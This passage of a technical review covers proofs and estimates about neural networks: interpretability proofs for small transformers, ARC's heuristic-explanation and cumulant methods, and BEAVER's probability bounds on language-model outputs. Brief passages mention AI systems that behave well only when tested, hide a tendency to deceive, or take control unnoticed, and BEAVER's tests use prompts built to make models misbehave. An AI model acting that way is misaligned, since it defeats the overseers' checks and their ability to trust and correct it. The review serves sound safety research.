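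Permutations of three objects illustrate the disagreement. If we place the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which we can write as a matrix. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network multiplies the matrices for x and y, then compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer z. To compare them, it undoes z after applying the product and adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. For the right answer, the triangle ends up where it started and the sum is 2. For wrong answers, the sum is 0 or −1. This extends the clock algorithm for modular addition from rotations to other movements.

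In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that each neuron instead recognises a set of permutations, typically those that send one particular object to one particular place. The neuron stays near zero when the combined permutation belongs to its set, and otherwise raises the scores of the answers outside the set. Together, many neurons would single out the right answer.

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not shown how they work together. In their account, the matrices move a fixed set of points among themselves, as a rotation moves the corners of the triangle, and each neuron deals with one pair of points. For five objects, the simplest such set has five points in four dimensions, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. This also explained the earlier puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than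 another of the same dimension. The rarer one needs at least ten points, and so 100 neurons.

To test the explanation, they wrote a program that works as follows.

1. Build an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of permutations, find how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Find an upper limit on how much of this lead the real network could lose because its weights differ from the idealised ones.
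4. Count the pairs for which the lead is greater than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

This procedure bounds the error of an idealised model, as the series for the pendulum's period does. It is also fast, because the second step needs only one run of the idealised network, whose symmetry makes the lead the same for every pair.

The team trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Their program took 0.75 seconds per network on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and proved nothing for about half. A similar program based on Stander and colleagues' explanation proved nothing for any network. The team couldn't get a useful bound from Chughtai and colleagues' explanation alone, because that explanation doesn't cover how the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices.

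When Wu and colleagues examined the networks whose proofs had failed, they found that many did not fit the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. Among the 55 networks without such a flaw, the average proved accuracy was 91.7%. The team looked for flaws after seeing which proofs had failed, so this figure supports the explanation less strongly than a prediction would have. But the failures did reveal an unnoticed gap in the team's understanding.

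Experiments that swapped values inside the networks had been less informative. Stander and colleagues had used them to support their explanation. But when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation can't be true, the results again seemed to support it.

### A layer of neurons as an integral

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU layers, which are harder to summarise. Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the ReLU layer in modular addition, but not how the layer turns one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for networks that use the pizza algorithm.

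In these networks, the ReLU layer has to double an angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to inputs at a particular angle φ, and its output weights peak at almost exactly 2φ. The angles of the neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues realised that adding up the neurons' outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral. If t is half the angle of a + b and u is the angle of the candidate answer, the integral is

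∫ ReLU(cos(t + φ)) cos(u + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2t − u),

taken over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when u = 2t, which is the right answer.

The infinitely wide layer is an idealisation, but standard mathematics gives a bound on the error from replacing its integral with rectangles. Yip and colleagues used this bound to prove that the error is smaller than the quantity the layer calculates, without running the network on every pair of inputs. The computation needed for the proof grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. They also found the same structure in another 150 transformers.

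Their analysis explained why the scores of some pizza networks look more like those of a clock network. These networks use a second frequency, twice the main one, to compensate for the pizza algorithm's weak scores on nearly opposite inputs.

### Whether a proof measures understanding

Gross and colleagues propose that the tightness of proofs and the computation they require can measure how well people understand a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a similar view, in which tightness reflects an explanation's accuracy and low computation reflects its simplicity. Using proofs has an advantage over testing explanations with flexible maps, which can do the network's computation themselves. Any computation the proof's program does is counted, and the program can't overstate the network's accuracy.

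Some of the evidence supports the proposal. Proofs that leave fewer numbers unexplained tend to be shorter. The brute-force proof needs 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ lists, so it leaves about 2³⁰ numbers unexplained. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴. Among proofs that use the simplified attention table, bounds were tighter for networks whose real table was closer to rank one. For one type of proof, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between the 151 networks.

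But across all of Gross and colleagues' strategies, those that used more understanding tended to give looser bounds, because their proofs were shorter and left out more of the network. A bound therefore helps judge an explanation only when compared with bounds from proofs that need similar amounts of computation. Even then, it partly reflects the proof writer's skill. The averaging trick raised the guaranteed accuracy of the same networks from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same computation, using a fact about the networks that the team already knew.

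A tight bound also doesn't require much insight into the algorithm. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy, yet it relies mainly on properties of the architecture and never uses the fact that the network attends to larger numbers. The proofs that use this fact guarantee lower accuracy. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight into the networks.

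Conversely, a correct explanation may support only a useless bound. If the rest of the weights are noise that nearly cancels, someone who knows the algorithm may have nothing left to understand, but a proof that allows for the worst case can still give a bound of zero. Gross and colleagues interpret poor bounds as a sign of gaps in understanding, but Wu and colleagues say a useless bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, since their program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. They also wrote the programs for both their own explanation and the rival one, and a supporter of the rival might have found a better proof. A high bound is good evidence for an explanation if the proof depends on it, but a low bound could result from a flawed explanation, noise in the weights or a weak proof.

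### Circuits with guarantees

A more modest aim is to prove which parts of a network matter, without explaining what they do. Researchers usually look for these parts, called a circuit, by removing components and checking on sample inputs that the output stays about the same. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the samples with a formal verifier. They join the full network and the proposed circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere near the chosen images. Their algorithm goes through the components one by one and removes each one it can prove unnecessary.

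They tested this on small image networks, using four image datasets. Circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the surrounding region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The verified circuits always did, as the method guarantees, and were only slightly larger. For CIFAR-10, they averaged 19 filters (groups of neurons that share weights), compared with 16 for circuits found by sampling. But finding a verified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes, while sampling took less than a second.

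These experiments set the removed components to zero, a value they may never take in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also verified circuits for every combination of values the removed components can take for images in the region. Ordinary circuits passed this test in 33% to 63% of cases.

Even a verified circuit may not be the only one. In an example from the same paper, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines six components by exclusive or. The result always equals x₂. One component equals x₂, so it forms a faithful circuit alone. Two other components, one equal to x₁ and one equal to the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂, also form a faithful circuit, because x₁ cancels out. This second circuit shares no components with the first, and it stops being faithful if either of its components is removed. Verification shows that both circuits are faithful but, as with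 the circuits of Méloux and colleagues, it doesn't identify one as the real mechanism.

The definition of the smallest circuit also affects how much computation it takes to find one. In 2025 Adolfi and colleagues proposed a weak standard, under which a circuit only has to contain at least one component whose removal breaks it. A search can find such a circuit in a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. If every component must be necessary, the number of checks can grow with the square of the network's size, and each check may be a slow verification problem.

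Other teams have applied verification to transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies that an observation about attention on a single input, such as which words get the most weight, still holds under a limited range of changes to that input. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explores compact proofs based on crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders whose features are shared across layers. It does not yet provide a formal proof, and it identifies having to write proofs by hand as the main obstacle for larger models.

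*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes changing the networks instead. It aims to prove narrow claims about small circuits, for example that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short program on every input in a stated range. After attempts to find suitable circuits in trained transformers failed, the researchers built circuits that a solver could check.

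## Small recurrent networks and random networks: estimates in place of proofs

The proofs about the largest-number transformer that took less computation gave weak bounds, mainly because they had to allow for the worst case in many small errors that nearly cancel in practice. ARC concluded that the problem is general. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal and proposes estimating what a network does from its weights, without trying to prove it.

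### Why ARC doesn't expect proofs to scale

A proof about a network has to allow for every way the network's parts could interact, including accidental interactions that have nothing to do with how it works. ARC gives the example of an image classifier in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later one. The weights between them suggest that the later neuron responds to the same curves. Proving this requires showing that no other neuron cancels the signal, which can't be done from the two neurons and the weights between them alone. Researchers usually assume that no such neuron exists until someone finds one.

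Mathematicians also find it hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. The digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros. The outputs of a good cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data, also look random, and nobody can prove that either. A large network probably contains a lot of patternless detail, so anyone trying to prove something about it would need many facts of this kind or have to use worst-case bounds instead.

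### Presuming independence

ARC instead assumes by default that there is no structure, then corrects the resulting guess for any structure that someone points out. ARC calls this default the presumption of independence, and calls an argument built on it a heuristic explanation. For the digits of π, the presumption gives the guess that a tenth are zeros.

A small logical circuit shows how such a guess can change. The circuit computes (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), where each input is independently true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate that the circuit outputs "true" 1/16 of the time. But the brackets share x₂, so the circuit outputs "true" whenever all three inputs are true, which happens 1/8 of the time. Anyone who notices the shared input should therefore revise the estimate from 1/16 to 1/8. A correct proof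 never needs this kind of revision, but a heuristic explanation can, so confidence in it depends on how thoroughly people have searched for structure that would change it.

ARC tried the approach on the largest-number transformer. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues, but approximates the error terms that the proof had to bound. ARC reports that the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds. The best of those proofs, excluding brute force, guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average, while the true average was 99.92%.

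The estimate's closeness to the true accuracy is alone only weak evidence for the explanation, because someone who knew nothing about the network and guessed 100% would also have been closer than the bounds. The estimate also lacks the bounds' main advantage, because it can overstate the accuracy. ARC therefore needs a way to distinguish a good explanation from a lucky guess.

### Counting surprise

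ARC's method is called surprise accounting, and it measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin that lands heads gives 1 bit and ten heads in a row give 10. The total for an explanation is

surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first part counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is even if we accept the explanation. The two parts correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but they have the same units, so we can add them.

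ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight inputs, which feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
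| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 "true" outputs carry 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. The outputs then carry only 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits.

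The next step compares 15 pairs of matching connections in the two halves. In each of the eight pairs from the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate, while in each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. This makes the halves disagree slightly more often than they would by chance, which raises the probability of "true" to 78.1%. Describing the pattern takes 15 bits and saves about as many, so the total hardly changes.

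Finally, each of the seven AND and OR gates in the top half has the opposite gate in the bottom half. "Not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half. For any input, one half outputs true, so the OR of the two halves is always true.

The designer had chosen the top half at random and made the bottom half by negating a copy of it, so there was no further structure to find. In general, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, a lookup table can also count as a good explanation of memorised facts, if no other explanation has less total surprise.

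Only the last of the three explanations of the circuit is also a proof. If the circuit had computed a hash function, treating its output as random would probably have been the best explanation available.

### The matching sampling principle

Surprise accounting sets a standard for full understanding. ARC now mostly uses a standard that it expects to be easier to meet. An estimate must be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. If a network's output has variance V, the average of N samples has an expected squared error of V/N. Reducing that error to ε²V therefore takes 1/ε² samples, or 10,000 when ε is 0.01.

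In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC conjectures that reasoning from a network's structure can always match this. The conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, concerns a network M with parameters θ. It holds that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every ε:

- G takes no more time than running the network on 1/ε² inputs, up to a constant factor.
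- G is at least as accurate as sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].
- G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network.

Here x is a random input, and c is a second random input called the context. E_x and E_c are averages over x and c, and Var_x is the variance over x. The explanation could contain the answer if there were no context, but G has to estimate a different average for each context, and there are too many for a short explanation to list them all.

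ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer gives a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

One of his examples is a function that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose we want its average over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰. We check 1,000 of them and get +1 for 520 and −1 for 480. Sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator treats the unchecked numbers as averaging zero, so it gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This is far more accurate, because the true average is very close to zero. But if some hidden pattern had made the true average 0.04, sampling would have been right immediately, while the mechanistic estimate would have stayed wrong until someone supplied the pattern.

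ARC accepts this drawback because it worries about AI systems that recognise tests and behave well only during them. Such a system's behaviour on tested inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on other inputs. ARC also hopes that using a system's structure will make the probabilities of rare events much easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating that by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

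### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026 ARC released a collection of small trained networks that it wanted other researchers to explain. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Such a network updates a list of hidden values, h, each time it reads a number:

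new h = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

Here x is the latest number, and W_hh and W_hi are weight matrices. After the network reads the last number, a third matrix, W_oh, turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. The input numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two hidden neurons. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and must pick the position of the smaller one. It is wrong on about one pair in 13,000. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ > x₁ and negative when x₁ > x₀. ARC deduced the error rate from the weights as follows.

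1. The network has only ReLUs and no biases. If we plot x₀ and x₁ on two axes, the plane therefore divides into wedges that meet at the origin, and Δ is linear in each one.
2. Rescaling the neurons turns the two input weights into +1 and −1 without changing what the network does. The signs and sizes of the other weights then imply that Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ in every wedge, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge.
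3. In four of the six wedges, the larger of a₀ and a₁ is the one that guarantees the right sign for Δ, so the network never makes a mistake there.
4. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. There, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network's answer therefore changes along a line that is tilted very slightly from the correct one, by about half of 1/2,048 radians.
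5. The network is wrong only in the two slivers between these lines, which together span about 1/2,048 radians. A full circle is 2π radians and the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000.

This is close to the measured rate. The argument took a few calculations, whereas measuring such a rare error by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

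ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in the explanation. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs of all ten parameters and the sizes of four of them, 4 come from comparing a₀ with a₁ in the first four wedges, and 22 come from the near equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two. Almost no surprise remains once we accept the explanation. Training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal, so 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that produced the network. For this reason, ARC is fairly comfortable claiming to understand the network fully.

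The explanation also shows how to design a perfect network by hand. After the network reads the first number, its hidden values are ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After it reads the second, they are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first hidden value minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. For the list 3, 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

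Checking wedges one at a time works only for tiny networks, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC used approximate symmetries among the neurons to reduce the work for a network that has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network.

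### A network with 432 parameters

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, their new values are approximately

- neuron 2: the sum of the old values of neurons 2 and 4
- neuron 4: ReLU(x − that sum), where x is the latest number.

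On the list 3, 5, 4, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 3 and 5, and neuron 4 takes the values 3, 2 and 0. Their sums are 3, 5 and 5, the largest number so far at each step. If every number so far is negative, the sum is 0. Neuron 7 stores the gap between this maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 store similar gaps, but neuron 6 leaves the second most recent number out of the maximum and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent. These gaps are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest.

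ARC used this idea to design a network with 22 hidden neurons that calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It is right 99% of the time. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so they are hard to study in small groups. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the errors affect the trained network's answers. ARC's findings are not enough to work out the trained network's accuracy, which is 95.3%, without running it.

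Sampling is hard to beat on such a small network. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Those runs estimate the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method would have to match that precision with no more computation. Checking every wedge takes far too long, and a description of the neurons doesn't produce an accuracy estimate. ARC expects that a successful method would have to combine the two approaches in an algorithm that runs mostly without human insight, and would consider this a major research breakthrough. To rule out luck, ARC suggests testing a method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

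ARC has set this as an open challenge. Paul Christiano (2026) announced his return as ARC's executive director in *Returning to ARC*, and wrote in the discussion below it that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. His assessment is harsher than AlgZoo's account of the ten-parameter network, perhaps because he had in mind a general method rather than an analysis by hand.

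In the same discussion, a commenter claimed to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights. The code is in a private repository, so others can't check it. The claimed figure also matches a sampled one to all six decimal places. Sampled figures contain random error, so such a close match would be unlikely unless both figures came from the same samples.

### Estimating random networks with cumulants

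ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In an MLP, every neuron in a layer feeds into every neuron in the next. The algorithm estimates the average of each output when the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. It works from the weights of one particular network, whereas most theories of wide networks describe the average behaviour of many random networks.

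For example, one can calculate the average output of a single ReLU neuron without samples. If its two inputs are independent standard normal variables with weights 3 and 4, their weighted sum z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25. The average of ReLU(z) is σ/√(2π), where σ is the standard deviation of z, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.

This is exact in the first layer. In the second, the incoming sums are only approximately normal, because ReLU outputs are not normal and several neurons share the same inputs. The approximation improves with width, since a sum of many small, nearly independent terms is close to normal.

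The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, tracks the remaining differences using cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher-order cumulants are all zero in a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

1. Choose the highest order to track, K. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are all zero except for the variances, which are 1.
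2. Calculate how the next weight matrix changes the cumulants. This step is exact. For example, the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.
3. Replace the ReLU with a series of polynomials, use them to estimate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs, and drop most of those above order K.
4. Repeat for each layer, and report the means at the end.

Earlier versions of this method stopped at order 2. To make higher orders work, Wu and colleagues had to treat some cumulants separately. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons in a layer, so its higher powers soon become negligible. A neuron's covariance with itself (its variance) doesn't shrink as n grows, so the algorithm has to calculate such terms more accurately. When the team removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks got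 wider.

### The speed-up and its limits

With the corrections, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. If K is 2, for example, the algorithm takes about as much computing as n samples but is about as accurate as n² samples, ignoring constant factors. Wu and colleagues prove that their best version reaches a squared error of order ε² in a time of order n/ε², a factor of n faster than sampling, which takes n²/ε². The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, a squared error of order 1/n² or less, and polynomials in place of ReLUs. It covers the average error over many random networks, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular one.

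The team tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, and ran up to 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, its best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four, they were about 10 to 100 times as efficient, and in some cases more. With eight, they did worse than sampling when K was 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the paper, acknowledges that the program often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it.

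The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU in four-layer networks with a rule that outputs 1 if the incoming sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3. With K = 3, the algorithm used about as much computing as 5,695 samples, and its typical error was under 30% even for probabilities near 1 in 570,000. That many samples would have only a 1% chance of including such an event. If they included none, the 3/N rule would give an upper limit of only about 1 in 1,900 for the probability. The algorithm beat sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

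These events were just large outputs from a random network. ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. Ordinary training may never encounter a dangerous event that happens once in a billion inputs, so it can't teach the network to avoid it. If an algorithm could estimate the event's probability from the weights, gradient descent could reduce that estimate directly. As a first test, the team used only estimates to train a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The team suspects that the estimates got worse as the weights became less random.

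ARC set up a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on its algorithm. The results so far confirm that depth is a weakness. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

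Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio was 1/8 in the first phase. In the second it is 1/64, as it was in the four-layer tests where their algorithm outperformed sampling. If sampling outperforms the algorithm again, the conjecture may be wrong, or the extra layers may make the algorithm too slow.

### What trained networks would need

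Cumulant propagation works on random networks because high-order cumulants are usually small, but training can make particular ones large. Suppose neurons A and B each output +1 or −1 at random, and training has made neuron C output their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances between them are zero. An algorithm that stopped at order 2 would estimate that all three output +1 with probability 1/8. The true probability is 1/4, because C is always +1 when A and B are. The third-order cumulant captures this connection, but a trained network might depend on connections among ten neurons or more. With 256 neurons, there are about 256¹⁰, or 10²⁴, cumulants of order ten, which is far too many to track.

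ARC therefore wants to give the algorithm advice about which cumulants matter. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the advice each time gradient descent changes the weights. The advice could describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights might be a typical sample, though ARC doesn't think this idea works exactly as stated.

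ARC wants to build up the advice during training, partly because the finished weights may not reveal enough. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals anything beyond the program's outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, researchers might be able to find it only by watching it form during training.

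ARC has made only partial progress with trained networks. By the end of 2025, it had partly solved the case of a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

Estimating how a model behaves on real inputs also requires facts that no one can deduce from its weights, such as how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC plans to learn such facts from samples and to use mechanistic reasoning only for the model itself. It argues for treating the two differently because training may have shaped the model to look good to people, while nothing has shaped the world's data to fool them. ARC has spent very little time on this part of the plan.

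### Objections and odds

The most basic objection is that finding an explanation may be far harder than training the network. ARC's plan requires a procedure that finds the explanation in roughly the time that training takes. Christiano describes the plan as relying on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explanations are not much harder to find than the regularities, which he gives a less than 50% chance. His main reason for optimism is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand too. He hopes that if gradient descent can find a network's complex behaviour, it can also find the explanation.

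Mathematics gives only limited support for this, since mathematicians can choose problems they expect to make progress on. The Hadamard conjecture, about square grids of 1s and −1s, is simple to state and most mathematicians expect it to be true, but a former ARC researcher says the team couldn't find a simple heuristic argument for it.

Critics also worry that a search for explanations could miss rare dangerous behaviour. If a search with limited computing starts with whatever helps the network perform well, it may never get to a tendency to deceive that hardly affects performance. It may also treat too much as brute fact. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and nothing inside the model explains that any further. But if the search also treats "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data, it will not have explained anything that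 matters for safety.

ARC's answer has become more ambitious. ARC now wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned, rather than explanations of selected behaviours. The estimator would handle patternless detail by using more computation. Only facts about the outside world would count as brute facts, and ARC would prefer simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack", to complicated ones about how the model behaves. If this worked, the explanation would have to include any learned tendency to deceive, because that tendency would be part of the structure. But this answer makes the first objection more serious, because explaining everything is harder than explaining a selection.

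Even with a perfect estimator, researchers would need a precise definition of what to estimate. One commenter on Christiano's announcement argued that whether a model acts as people intend depends on the people and the situation, so it can't be determined from the weights alone. Christiano plans to ask, for example, how likely it is that people investigating an incident would find something that looked badly wrong. He concedes that this would miss a model that took control so thoroughly that investigators noticed nothing, and says this part of the theory is far from complete.

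Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks the project is worth pursuing at those odds because success would greatly reduce the risk that AI systems escape human control. The former ARC researcher puts the chance close to zero. Christiano also says the plan now includes specific claims that tests can refute, so there is a significant probability that ARC would discover a failure within 6 to 12 months.

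## Language models: what can be proved about their outputs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the text so far and gives every token a probability of coming next. The computer picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a special token that ends the response.

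The verifiers that certify image classifiers don't suit text generation. They bound the effect of small changes to pixel values, but tokens are discrete, and replacing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. A verifier would also have to cover hundreds of forward passes, with a random choice of token after each. The property to be proved must also be stated formally, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmless answer.

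Choosing tokens at random also limits what can be proved about a model's output. The formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the model can produce any text within its length limit, including a stranger's email address. A proof can show at most that such an output is unlikely.

### Why querying the model isn't enough

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that only queries a model may have to try every allowed prompt. If it skipped one, the model might misbehave on that prompt alone, and the verifier would see the same answers as from a model that never misbehaves. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of ten tokens. Trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 10²⁰ times the age of the universe,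 and real prompts often run to thousands of tokens.

This limit doesn't apply to a verifier that uses the weights, that can exploit structure in the set of prompts, or that considers one prompt at a time, as the most practical method so far does.

### Bounding the responses to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a constraint. The user supplies an oracle, a second program that checks whether a complete response satisfies the constraint. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model begins with "ls" with probability 0.6 and then continues with "-la" with probability 0.6, it begins with "ls -la" with probability 0.36.

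BEAVER keeps a tree of the responses it has explored. At any time,

lower bound = total probability of the responses found to satisfy the constraint

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the responses found to violate it.

The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the responses not yet explored. Both bounds are correct whenever the program stops, because the lower bound holds even if all of those responses violate the constraint, and the upper bound holds even if they all satisfy it.

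Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that is asked to list the files in a directory and answers with a computer command. The oracle rejects any response containing "rm", which deletes files, or either of two other risky strings. BEAVER always explores the most probable unfinished response next. Leaving aside the exact order, it proceeds as follows.

1. The first forward pass gives six possible beginnings, including "ls" (0.60), "echo" (0.15) and "rm" (0.12).
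2. Exploring "ls" leads to two complete responses, "ls -la" (0.30) and "ls" alone (0.18). The oracle accepts both, so the lower bound rises to 0.48.
3. Exploring "echo" leads to another acceptable response with probability 0.10, which raises the lower bound to 0.58.
4. Exploring "rm" leads to a command that deletes the home directory, with probability 0.09. The upper bound falls to 0.91.

BEAVER stops when no unexplored item has a probability above a tolerance ε, which is 0.08 here. The final gap can be wider than ε because it is the total probability of all the unexplored items. In this example, eight unexplored items with probabilities of at most 0.06 each add up to a gap of 0.33.

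Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes than one that always extends the most probable unfinished response. By definition, every method has to extend all unfinished responses with a probability above ε. Extending a response can't raise its probability, so a method that always takes the most probable one extends only these, and there are eight of them in the example.

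The claim covers only methods that extend one response per forward pass and query the oracle only about complete responses. A method that rejected "rm" and "chmod", two of the forbidden strings, as soon as they appeared would need three fewer passes in the example and lower the upper bound to 0.83. BEAVER includes this shortcut for constraints that, once violated, stay violated whatever tokens follow.

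### Results on five models

The revised version of the paper reports tests of three constraints on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The first is that a response contains none of 3,294 email addresses from the archives of the energy company Enron. The second is that C or C++ code matches none of a list of insecure patterns. The third is that Detoxify, a trained classifier, doesn't rate the text as toxic. Responses could have at most 16 tokens in the first test and 32 in the others.

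The team used 300 prompts per constraint, most of which combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. They called a prompt risky if the model's probability of violating the constraint was above 10%, and safe otherwise. If the bounds on that probability lay on both sides of 10%, they left the prompt unclassified.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
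|---|---|---|
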